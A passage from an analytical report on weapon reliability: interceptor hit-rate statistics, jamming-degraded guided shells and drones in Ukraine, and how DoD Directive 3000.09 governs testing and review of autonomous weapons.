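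A new interceptor would start with no intercept record. The Pentagon plans to buy 21 Next Generation Interceptors for service and ten for testing, and ten hits out of ten would still allow a failure rate of up to 26%. The interceptor has not yet reached intercept testing. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reported in August that motor problems had delayed it by 18 months.

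### Four interceptors and a shared fault

Commanders can compensate for an unreliable interceptor by firing several. The memo of October 2025 was a response to a film in which two interceptors miss a single missile. At 57% each, and with independent failures, two would both miss 18% of the time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2025) points out that a real missile would face more than two, and the Society expects four or five for each object that might be the warhead. Four independent interceptors would all miss with a probability of

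0.43^4 ≈ 3.4%

so at least one would hit about 97% of the time. The uncertainty in the test record carries over to this figure, which is 81% if the true hit rate is 34% and 99.8% if it is 78%.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that interceptors fail independently. Identical kill vehicles share any design flaw, much as separately written programs can share mistakes. Interceptors fired at one missile also depend on the same few radars and satellites, and a sensor problem contributed to the January 2010 miss. An enemy can also cause shared failures by attacking a radar or using a decoy good enough to draw the whole salvo.

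Let p be the probability that one interceptor fails, c the probability of a shared fault that stops all of them, and q the probability that an interceptor fails when there is no shared fault. Then

p = c + (1 − c) × q

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 11%, about a quarter of the 43% chance that an interceptor fails. Solving for q gives 36%. The probability that all four fail is

c + (1 − c) × q^4 = 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.36^4 ≈ 12.5%

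The salvo now succeeds 87.5% of the time instead of 97%, although each interceptor is exactly as reliable as before. Adding more interceptors barely helps:

| Chance of a shared fault | Two interceptors | Four interceptors | Eight interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| 11% | 77.6% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

If c is the probability that a shared failure defeats every interceptor in a salvo, no salvo, however large, can succeed more often than 1 − c. Mixing kill-vehicle types would remove some shared faults, but would not protect against a radar failure or a convincing decoy. The flight tests are not enough to determine c, because only one of them fired two interceptors and none fired four.

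Decoys and large salvos also use up the stock of interceptors. At four interceptors per object, 44 interceptors cover 11 objects, so one warhead and ten decoys would use them all if GMD could not tell the warhead from the decoys. The Society's larger test case, a salvo of ten North Korean missiles without decoys, would take 40 interceptors. If failures were independent, the chance of stopping all ten warheads would be about 71%.

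### The missile wars since 2024

Other American interceptors have been used against large real attacks. Collins told Congress that Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles, over 150 drones and 30 cruise missiles on 13 April 2024, and more than 200 ballistic missiles on 1 October 2024. Further attacks followed in June 2025 and March 2026. He said that Israeli, American and partner forces defeated these attacks, and that the defence network was performing "exactly as intended" in the 2026 fighting. His agency developed much of that network and analysed its performance.

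DOT&E is more cautious. It credits Aegis warships with engaging Iranian missiles, and says that THAAD, a ground-based system against short- to intermediate-range missiles, demonstrated capability against Iranian and Houthi ones. Patriot showed "some capability" when Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. DOT&E has no access to the US Army's data on Patriot's use against Russian weapons in Ukraine. Its public chapter gives no interception rate for any of the three systems. Israel's Iron Dome has a published interception rate of 80% to 90% against short-range rockets, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* treats it as a claim.

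Such rates are hard to check from outside, as the argument over Patriot's performance in 1991 showed. Still, the wars have produced evidence that test ranges could not. THAAD hit its target in all 16 scored intercept attempts through 2021, but the Missile Defense Agency has since changed THAAD's software and radar hardware in response to real attacks. DOT&E wants operational tests of those changes.

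Peters cites the wars in Ukraine and Israel as realistic tests of missile defence. The physicist Paul Dimotakis replied in Science News that this mixes "apples and oranges", because none of the missiles shot down was an ICBM. The wars are evidence about part of GMD, since its command network and some of its radar types were in use in the Middle East. But they did not test its interceptors or its ability to pick out a warhead among decoys in space. Defence against nuclear missiles must also meet a higher standard, because stopping 90% of conventional missiles prevents most of the damage, but stopping 90% of ten nuclear warheads would on average let one through.

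## Guided shells and drones under jamming in Ukraine

GMD has flown too few tests to give a precise hit rate. In Ukraine, both armies fire thousands of guided weapons, so observers can measure a hit rate quickly, but the enemy keeps changing it. The best-documented case is Excalibur, an American artillery shell that navigates by satellite. Its crew enters the target's coordinates before firing, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it has to navigate on its own in flight, and Russian jammers targeted that navigation.

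### Excalibur's record before Ukraine

A GPS receiver in the shell works out the shell's position from satellite time signals, and inertial sensors track its movement. A jammer can drown out the satellite signals with noise, so the shell has to rely on its inertial sensors, whose errors grow during flight. A jammer can also send false signals (spoofing) to lead the shell off course.

The US Army expected jamming and tested for it. In one series in 2009, it fired 28 shells of version Ia-2 and jammed GPS for 26 of them. *Excalibur*, DOT&E's entry on the shell for that year, gives an average miss of less than 10 metres, though only 21 shells worked properly. The 2010 entry covers the operational test, in which the same version had an effect on the target in 17 of 21 missions (81%, with an exact 95% interval of 58% to 95%). Nine of the 18 shells that crews fired with the largest propellant charge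 never reached their target. The Army could work around that fault, because the next charge down gave 98% of the required range.

Version Ib did better in early 2014. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, it was 97% reliable against a requirement of 90%, with a median miss of 2 metres. It met its accuracy requirement with or without jamming, though the public report does not describe the jammers. By October 2010, American crews had fired 202 shells of the earliest Excalibur version in Iraq and Afghanistan, with 87% reliability in both countries, but neither opponent could jam GPS as Russia can.

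### How far the hit rate fell

The best-known figures come from testimony to the US Congress. In his written testimony, *Too Critical to Fail*, Patt (2024) wrote that Excalibur shells hit their targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them and 6% of the time after six weeks. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, credits the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. In the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* (2024), Patt said the same fall took "a matter of a few months".

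Two months later, American newspapers reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments. The Washington Post, in an article the Sun Journal also ran, reported that the hit rate fell from above 50% in early 2023 to below 10% several months later. The New York Times saw one report and had another described to it, according to its article in The Japan Times (2024). Kyiv Post and Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* relay the New York Times figures, which cover nearly 3,000 shells from December 2022 to August 2023.

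| Account | Early rate | Late rate | Time between | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patt, in writing | 70% | 6% | Six weeks | "Efficiency" in hitting targets |
| House Armed Services Committee, Patt's spoken version | 70% | 6% | A few months | "Effectiveness" of the targeting system |
| Sun Journal, Ukrainian assessment | Over 50% | Under 10% | Several months | Hits that observers saw |
| Online.UA, Ukrainian report | 55% (January 2023) | 6% (August 2023) | Seven months | Confirmed hits |

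The 6% figure appears in both the testimony and the Ukrainian report, so the two may share a source. The Ukrainian figures have dates and a sample size, so they are a better guide to how fast accuracy fell. Patt's 70% may date from 2022, when, according to Ukrainian commanders, the shells were very accurate.

These numbers can't be compared with the Army's 97%, which is the share of shells that worked as designed. A shell that works as designed but follows false satellite data could count as reliable and still miss. The Ukrainian assessment also cautions that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many went unobserved. If its analysts divided confirmed hits by all shells fired, they counted every unobserved hit as a miss. For example, if crews fired 100 shells in a month and 20 hit, but observers watched only half the shots, the reported hit rate would be about 10% instead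 of 20%.

The reported costs do not quite match the hit rates either. The cost of a successful strike reportedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, and at the worst point one shell in 19 hit. That implies a price of $100,000 per shell. At that price, $300,000 per strike means one hit in three, not 55%. Kyiv Post adds that nobody has published what counted as a hit, and that wrong target coordinates or skipped programming steps could also have caused misses. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and the Ukrainians could not explain why.

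Such problems could explain part of the fall but probably not most of it. In January 2023 Excalibur's hit rate was about at the low end of the 2010 interval. By August it had fallen to about a tenth of its January level, and the Ukrainian assessment attributed the drop to jamming. Russia had placed jammers around fixed targets such as headquarters, which are the kind of target an expensive precision shell is meant for.

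### Other weapons declined at other speeds

JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into GPS-guided ones, reached Ukraine in February 2023. Within weeks the bombs began missing their targets, by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States delivered a version more resistant to jamming in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its low in July, though the Ukrainian assessment puts the rate above 60% for much of the year.

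The GBU-39, a small American glide bomb, hit its target nearly 90% of the time when dropped from aircraft. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab also made a version launched from the ground by rocket, which Ukrainian officials found ineffective. The air-dropped bomb's record was therefore poor evidence of how the ground-launched version would perform. Ukrainian officials expected whatever was working in spring 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

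Defences also become less effective when the attacker adapts. In areas that Patriot defends, the interception rate against Russia's Iskander ballistic missiles dropped to 15% over 2024, according to RUSI's *Iskander*. It recovered briefly in mid-2025 and then fell again. RUSI urges caution with average interception rates, which are as hard to check as they were in 1991.

### What share of small drones hit

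First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target by radio. Jamming can break the radio link in flight. RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a survey of the fighting in 2024, estimates that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian FPVs fail to reach their targets, depending on the pilot's skill and the target's location (quoted in *Engines of war*). Earlier, in *Ukraine’s Cheap Drones Are Decimating Russia’s Tanks* (2024), the analyst Rob Lee had put overall FPV accuracy below 50%. Long-range strike drones do worse against well-defended targets, according to a RUSI estimate reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

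Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a much higher figure, Ukrainian estimates that drones contributed to up to 80% of the Russian targets hit. This is a share of targets hit, not of drones launched, so most drones could still miss. An army that launches thousands of drones a day can lose four out of five and still do most of its damage with the rest.

Automated terminal guidance is meant to raise the hit rate. The pilot marks a target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the radio link is lost. Independent hit rates for such drones are scarce, and a developer's figure depends heavily on whether it is counted from launch or from lock-on. If 100 drones take off, 50 get close enough to lock on to a target, and 40 hit, the developer can truthfully advertise an 80% hit rate per lock-on, but the rate per launch is 40%. The software can also fail in a way that a manual drone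 cannot, by losing the marked target and following something else.

The US Marine Corps chose two strike drones that cost far more than ordinary FPVs, but a high hit rate on a US test range would be weak evidence of how well they would work against Russian jammers. The Excalibur guided shell passed its jamming tests and still lost accuracy in Ukraine.

### Combat as a test range

The war has produced a rough way to test weapons by using them. An observer or a reconnaissance drone watches the target, the crew notes whether the weapon hit, and the result goes to the manufacturer or to programmers in the unit. Patt wrote that a radio lasts about three months before Russian jamming forces Ukrainians to reprogram or replace it, though at the hearing he said three weeks. He said a new weapon's peak lasts about two weeks. Defences can also adapt quickly. Zvook, a Ukrainian system that detects drones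 by their sound, can learn a new type from a week of recordings, according to *Engines of war*.

The records are patchy, and strike videos are a biased sample because units publish their successes. Some videos show FPV drones hitting tanks that their crews had already abandoned. In RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024), a Ukrainian officer recalls seeing his gun "destroyed" several times online while it still worked. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that soldiers readily generalize from success with one system, since each unit sees only its own part of the war.

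Soldiers also stop using weapons that disappoint them, which ends data collection on those weapons. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, said of troops fighting for their lives that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside." If a weapon hits 20% of the time, there is a 51% chance that its first three shots all miss. About half of the units that tried it would therefore give up on it, although many FPV drones perform about as well.

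On 2 October 2024, Russia launched 105 Shahed-type attack drones, and 23 of them (22%) disappeared, apparently because of Ukrainian jamming. On 1 and 2 December, 50 of 110 (45%) disappeared, according to Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024), which summarises an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. Some of the lost drones veered into Russian or Belarusian airspace. Ukraine can count a lost drone as a successful defence and Russia can count it as a miss, but neither count shows what the drone hit when it came down.

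Friendly losses are just as hard to count. The EurAsian Times' *Russia ‘Smashing’ 330 Ukrainian UAVs Per Day* quotes a RUSI study that put Ukraine's drone losses at about 10,000 a month and found that Russian jamming crews had "minimal interest" in avoiding interference with their own side. RUSI's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) cites an earlier RUSI paper that described "serious electronic fratricide". On civilian harm, ISW assembled a dataset of Russian FPV strikes from August to December 2025 but calls it illustrative because many strikes go unreported or unverified. Even with a complete list, estimating the rate of unintended engagements would require separating mistakes from deliberate attacks and knowing how many drones had flown near civilians.

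### A hit rate that decays

A simple model shows what adaptation does to an estimate. Let H₀ be the hit rate when a weapon arrives and d the fraction of it that the enemy removes each month. After t months without an update, the hit rate is

H₀ × (1 − d)^t

The Ukrainian report gives 55% in January 2023 and 6% seven months later, so

1 − d = (6/55)^(1/7) ≈ 0.73

and Excalibur lost about 27% of its remaining hit rate each month. The model then predicts 8% for July, and the report gives 7%. Patt's written figures, a fall from 70% to 6% in six weeks, imply a loss of about 83% a month.

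Now suppose that a software update restores the full 55% each time, and that the rate falls in monthly steps:

| Update | Average hit rate over a year | Shells per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 6.0 |
| Every six months | 29% | 3.5 |
| Every three months | 41% | 2.4 |
| Every month | 55% | 1.8 |

At the faster rate of decay, updates every three months would give an average of only 22%. Updates may also restore less each time. If each one brought back 80% of the previous peak, the peak would fall from 55% to 23% after four updates.

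The model also gives the useful life of an estimate. If the hit rate falls by 27% a month, a measured rate is a quarter too high after about three weeks. Measuring a rate of 55% to within ten percentage points requires observing about 95 shells. Ukraine fired about 330 a month, so the measurement takes about nine days, which leaves roughly two weeks to use the estimate. If the hit rate falls by 83% a month, the estimate is a quarter too high after about four days, which is less time than the measurement takes.

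Pooling old data gives Waymo its narrow intervals, but here it overstates the current hit rate. Combining equal numbers of shells from each month from January to August would give a hit rate of 23%, nearly four times the August rate.

Real declines are less regular than this. If Patt is right about a two-week peak, a weapon's hit rate holds steady until the enemy understands the weapon, then drops sharply. The GBU-39's hit rate had hardly declined when the Ukrainians assessed it. The fraction d depends on how hard the enemy tries to counter a weapon, so a rare weapon that the enemy ignores may keep its hit rate for a long time.

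### The case for learning in combat

Range tests can never fully reproduce the enemy, while in combat weapons face the actual jammers and terrain and are used by the actual crews. Common failures also show up quickly in combat. The decline of the Excalibur guided shell was plain within months, and no test at home had predicted it.

At the House hearing, Richard Murray, a Caltech engineer who had co-chaired a Pentagon study of military software, also said that the longer an update is delayed, the more risk soldiers face. In the model, with 100 shells fired a month, an update at the end of the third month gives about 124 hits over the next three months, compared with 48 without it. If approval takes those three months, the hit rate keeps falling in the meantime, and the enemy may have changed its jamming by the time the update arrives.

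Patt offers some evidence that adapting quickly helps. He wrote that Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers are about 50% efficient, or two drones per hit, while those that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20%, or five drones per hit. Some of the gap may have other causes, since a unit that attracts programmers may also attract better pilots. But the comparison fits what happened to JDAM, whose improved guidance took about three months to arrive and then faced new countermeasures within weeks.

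Lessons from Ukraine may not apply to other armies. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* argues that the more Russian forces concentrate on countering Ukrainian drones, the less they can prepare for NATO's traditional strengths. A NATO army that relied on drones instead would face the defences Russia has practised most.

### Rare failures

Armies can estimate miss rates in combat because misses are frequent and each one wastes only a shell or a drone. Measuring any failure rate to within 20%, including the rate of car deaths, takes about 96 failures. When 45% of Excalibur shells missed, gunners saw 96 misses in about 213 shots. Measuring how often drones attack their own side's trenches to the same precision would take about 96 such attacks.

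Heavy use provides less evidence than it might seem to, because many companies make the drones. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, more than 500 Ukrainian companies were producing 4.5 million FPVs a year by 2025. If Ukraine flew them all at a steady pace, it would fly about 260,000 in three weeks, the shorter of Patt's figures for the life of a radio. If those drones were all identical and none attacked friendly troops, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about one such attack per 87,000 flights. But an average company's share is only about 520 drones in three weeks, which gives a bound of about 0.6% per flight. At that rate, one company's drones could attack friendly troops up to about 50 times a year.

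Frequent updates also create a risk of common-cause failure, because one mistake can affect every drone that receives the update. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 1% chance of containing a severe fault that hurried checks miss. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is then about 4% with quarterly updates and about 11% with monthly updates. Commanders can limit the damage by giving each update to a few units first, which would quickly expose a fault that appears in one flight out of ten. But 300 clean flights only show that the failure rate is probably below 1% per flight, and at that rate an army that flies 12,000 drones a day could have up to 120 failures on the first day of full release.

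## What DoD Directive 3000.09 requires before an autonomous weapon is fielded

DoD Directive 3000.09 sets out how the US military must judge an autonomous weapon before it enters service. The Department of Defense first issued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced that text with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions aim to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, but neither contains a failure rate.

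The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare describes a widespread belief, inside and outside the Pentagon, that it does. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "lays out requirements". According to Breaking Defense, he called the new text "not a major policy change".

### Which systems the rules cover

The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that attacks any tank of a certain model it finds is therefore autonomous, even if a person chose the model.

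The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles or weapons that an operator steers by hand. Both versions also exclude autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", without giving a reason. Software that picked its own targets on an enemy's computer networks would therefore not need the tests or approvals that a missile needs, although a mistake could shut down a hospital on the same network.

Software that helps people choose targets can also fall outside the rules, because they apply only to weapons. Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labelled as a military site. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the strike brought scrutiny of the military's use of AI models to identify targets, but it does not establish that a model chose the school. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating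 the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A wrong entry in a target list would then count as a weapon failure. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap in the definitions, because there is no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons".

### What the tests have to show

Every weapon under the directive must undergo verification, validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Under the 2023 text, this work and the accompanying training must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input, and it must be robust enough to minimise failures.

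The 2012 text required measures that "will ensure" much the same results. No test programme could meet that standard if it is taken literally, because the upper bound on the failure rate stays above zero however many trials pass without a failure. The 2023 wording is more accurate, but it allows officials to accept some doubt without limiting how much. The testing rules in Section 3 still open with "to ensure".

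The phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" was also new in 2023. Testers therefore don't have to stage every countermeasure an enemy could conceivably try, but someone has to predict which ones the enemy will manage to use. This is hard to predict. For example, the Excalibur shell passed the US Army's jamming tests, but Russian jammers later defeated it.

Section 3 also requires testers to look for behaviour that the designers did not anticipate and to test repeatedly for weaknesses to cyberattack. If the weapon uses AI, they must show that it is robust and that programmers can quickly rework its algorithms with new data. These rules apply even to weapons that DOT&E, the independent test office, does not oversee. Quick reprogramming helps against an enemy who keeps adapting, but each new version starts with its own short test record.

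The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, to include human error, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations as well as broken parts and bad code. By this definition, an Excalibur shell that missed because of jamming failed, even if it worked as designed. To "minimise" failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. This expressly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. That qualification is sensible, but it makes the standard depend on what officials find acceptable.

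### The two senior reviews

The armed services and the test offices are responsible for testing. Most new autonomous weapons must also have approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development is the stage when the Pentagon commits to engineering a particular design. Fielding means putting a weapon, including a prototype, into operational use.

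| Question | Review before formal development | Review before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Reliability | Plans for realistic tests, to "a sufficient standard" | Tests that assess reliability under realistic conditions |
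| Bystanders | Design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets" | No separate criterion |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Training, doctrine and controls have demonstrated it |
| Corrections | No criterion | Tests have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour in time |
| Monitoring | No criterion | A way to spot changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use |
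| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

The new version adds criteria on bystanders, corrections and monitoring to the 2012 list, so it is stricter in these respects. But the phrase "a sufficient standard" applies only to the test plans. Before fielding, the officials verify that tests assessed the weapon's reliability in a way that reflects the possible consequences of a mistake, and that its safety features minimise failures, but neither criterion sets a pass mark. DOT&E judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the test standards and has a representative on the working group that supports the reviewers, but it is not among the officials who approve the weapons.

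Past decisions might show what evidence the reviewers accept, but the Pentagon does not discuss them. According to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by Lawfare, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews after the revision, a spokesperson said the department could not comment on any particular weapon. DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming". Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have rejected weapons, approved some in secret or had few to consider.

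### Weapons that skip the reviews

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts the following weapons from the senior reviews, though not from the testing rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions
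- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment

The 2023 directive added an exemption from review for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. There is a good case for lighter review of defensive weapons, because a missile may arrive before a person can approve each step, and an operator can still intervene. But these weapons also encounter many friendly aircraft. Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, would probably qualify for the exemption for defensive systems if the Army proposed it today. The 2012 directive barred exempt defensive systems from selecting humans as targets, and the 2023 version limits them to targeting equipment. An aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a pilot in it, so neither version would have required a review of Patriot.

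The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons matters most for drones that finish their attack without a radio link. If a pilot marks the target, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, although its software may lose the target and follow something else. Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch are also semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. For these missiles, the directive relies on the crew's procedures to make it likely that only the intended target is in view when the seeker switches on.

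The failure rate of such a missile depends heavily on traffic. If another vehicle were in view on one launch in 20, and the seeker selected it half the time, the rate of unintended engagements would be 2.5% per launch. On a busy road, with another vehicle in view on half of all launches, the same missile would have a rate of 25%.

The 2012 version required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that it would not choose new targets by itself if it lost communications, for example because of jamming. The 2023 version drops that wording and requires only that an exempt semi-autonomous weapon have no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A weapon that chose its own targets after losing its link would arguably have such a mode, but the 2012 version was more explicit.

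Officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 text did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that limit, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules. Congress included a section on notification of these waivers in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, that section also has provisions on legal reviews.

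### Testing again after a change

A modified weapon needs new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those that officials approved. Smaller changes need only more testing. The 2012 version required verification and further testing for any change after the first operational test, including a software test to check that the change had not damaged safety features. The 2023 version requires "appropriate" testing as DOT&E directs, using the best means available. DOT&E can therefore match the testing to the risk, and the outcome depends more on that office.

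The tests concentrate on a weapon's operating states, which are the possible combinations of its settings and status, and on the possible transitions between them. The F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 shows why, since it followed from a new combination of launcher and computer settings, without any change to the software. The directive's monitoring rule, which covers changes in a weapon's design and operational environment, might catch such a case, but only if somebody recognised a new procedure as a change of either kind.

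Testing every state soon becomes impractical. A weapon with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible states and about a million possible moves from one state to another. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one state is below 5% per use takes 59 trials without a failure, so doing this for every state would take about 60,000 trials. Designers can reduce the number of states to test by blocking dangerous combinations of settings, and simulation can cover many of the others.

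Retests are also poor at showing that a safety feature has not got worse. Suppose an update raises the rate of unintended engagements from 0.1% to 0.5% per use. A campaign of 300 trials on the new version would still have a 22% chance of finishing without one:

(1 − 0.005)^300 ≈ 0.22

The testers would report no failures, as they did for the old version, even though the weapon is now five times as likely to attack the wrong target.

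In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of roughly half of DOT&E's staff, leaving fewer people to supervise this work than when the Pentagon wrote the 2023 text. The directive still makes the office responsible for setting standards for operational tests, approving the test plans of major programmes and deciding which software changes need another operational test. The office will probably examine fewer changes or examine them less closely, but the public record does not show how many retests the cut has prevented.

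Monitoring after fielding may be patchy too. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published a review of ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Officials on six had identified risks in operational use. The review concerned the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, not compliance with Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with those principles. Some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps to teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

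### How much confidence is sufficient?

The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The phrase appears in a sentence about research priorities, next to the development of new test methods. The wording could mean that the under secretary must see that the thresholds are set, or only that research should work towards them. The directive gives no figure for these thresholds, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since.

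"Sufficient confidence" needs at least two numbers, a failure rate and the confidence that the true rate is lower. If p is the failure rate and C the confidence, the number of clean trials is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a few possible choices, this gives:

| Failure rate to rule out, per use | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
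| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 80% to 99% takes less than three times as many trials, while demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" therefore matters less than the lack of a stated acceptable failure rate. An official who required 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100 uses would need fewer trials than one who accepted 80% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000.

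The directive requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, the department's general standard for system safety. Its appendix includes an example scale of hazard probabilities that ends with "improbable", a chance below one in a million over an item's life. The standard does not rely on such probabilities alone for software, because it is hard to determine how likely a software function is to fail. Instead, it bases the amount of design and test work on how much control the software has and how much harm it could do. Civil aviation takes much the same approach in DO-178.

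The directive ties the standard to the consequences of failure, which could still produce a number. Suppose, for illustration, that a type of weapon will pass 10,000 civilian vehicles during a campaign, and that officials accept one mistaken attack on average. The error rate must then be at most one in 10,000 vehicles, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 observations without an error. If each test flight passes 100 vehicles, 300 flights would supply them. But if the weapon tends to mistake all the vehicles on a flight or none, the testers have just 300 independent trials, which show only that less than 1% of flights go wrong.

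The threshold would also have to change with the size of the force, because a limit on the failure rate per use doesn't limit a fleet's total failures. If the Pentagon bought 100 times as many of these weapons and they passed a million vehicles, the same failure rate would mean about 100 mistaken attacks.

Even with a threshold of this kind, officials would have to judge how often the enemy will use untested countermeasures and how badly the weapon would perform against them. Nothing requires them to record that judgment as a number. If they did, a later investigator could compare it with what happened in combat.

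Simulation can fill some of the gap, and the directive requires automated tools such as modelling and simulation for software retests "whenever feasible". Confidence at fielding will then come from live trials, simulation and expert opinion, and the directive gives no rule for combining them.

### The update that NSPM-11 ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. No update had appeared in public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the only available guide to the Pentagon's test rules, though the department may have a newer version that it has not released.

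The memorandum offers some clues to what an update might require. It requires AI systems throughout the national security agencies to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to undergo "rigorous" testing. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it does not exclude cyber tools. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended conditions. An enemy tries to create such circumstances, so a serious test of robustness would need to go beyond the planned operational profile. But the definition does not specify the level of performance.

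Trump also ordered plans for an AI test range, subject to funding, and standard methods for testing AI in national security. Officials had to submit the methods by 3 October, with publication only "where appropriate", so the public may never see any failure-rate thresholds they include.

The case for rewriting the directive comes largely from the speed of change. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office oversees the thresholds, told senators in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times. He cited new capabilities, enemy threats and lessons from Iran. He expected different levels of risk for different autonomous systems, which could mean separate thresholds for, say, a mine-clearing robot and a weapon that hunts vehicles. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that the directive did not anticipate the current pace of AI targeting.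 The administration was asking for $55 billion for the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons, up from $225 million. Spending on that scale would increase the use of these weapons, so the same failure rate would lead to many more failures.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that a fast rewrite will weaken the tests. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses" testing. According to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, and whether the department had considered that an adversary might deliberately cause an incident to damage American access to foreign bases. An enemy who lures a weapon into attacking civilians or allies is trying to raise the rate of unintended engagements, not the miss rate. A test against jammers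 and decoys meant to protect enemy targets would not measure the rate of unintended engagements.

Horowitz, who is now outside government, is less worried. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was flexible enough for new technology and that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in its weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in reliability because an unreliable weapon endangers their own troops. They notice misses quickly, but unintended engagements may be too rare to show up before a weapon is in wide use. The directive demands "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it allows autonomous weapons, which need no human approval for each target. That is a weaker requirement than a Defense Department official described when he or she told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop".

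The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the Pentagon could not change them by itself. It would also require the department to report incidents and details of its safety tests to Congress. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved the rules. Incident reports would help outsiders estimate failure rates, but only if they included how much the weapons had been used, which the published counts of Patriot's mistaken engagements did not.

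### A command with its own testers

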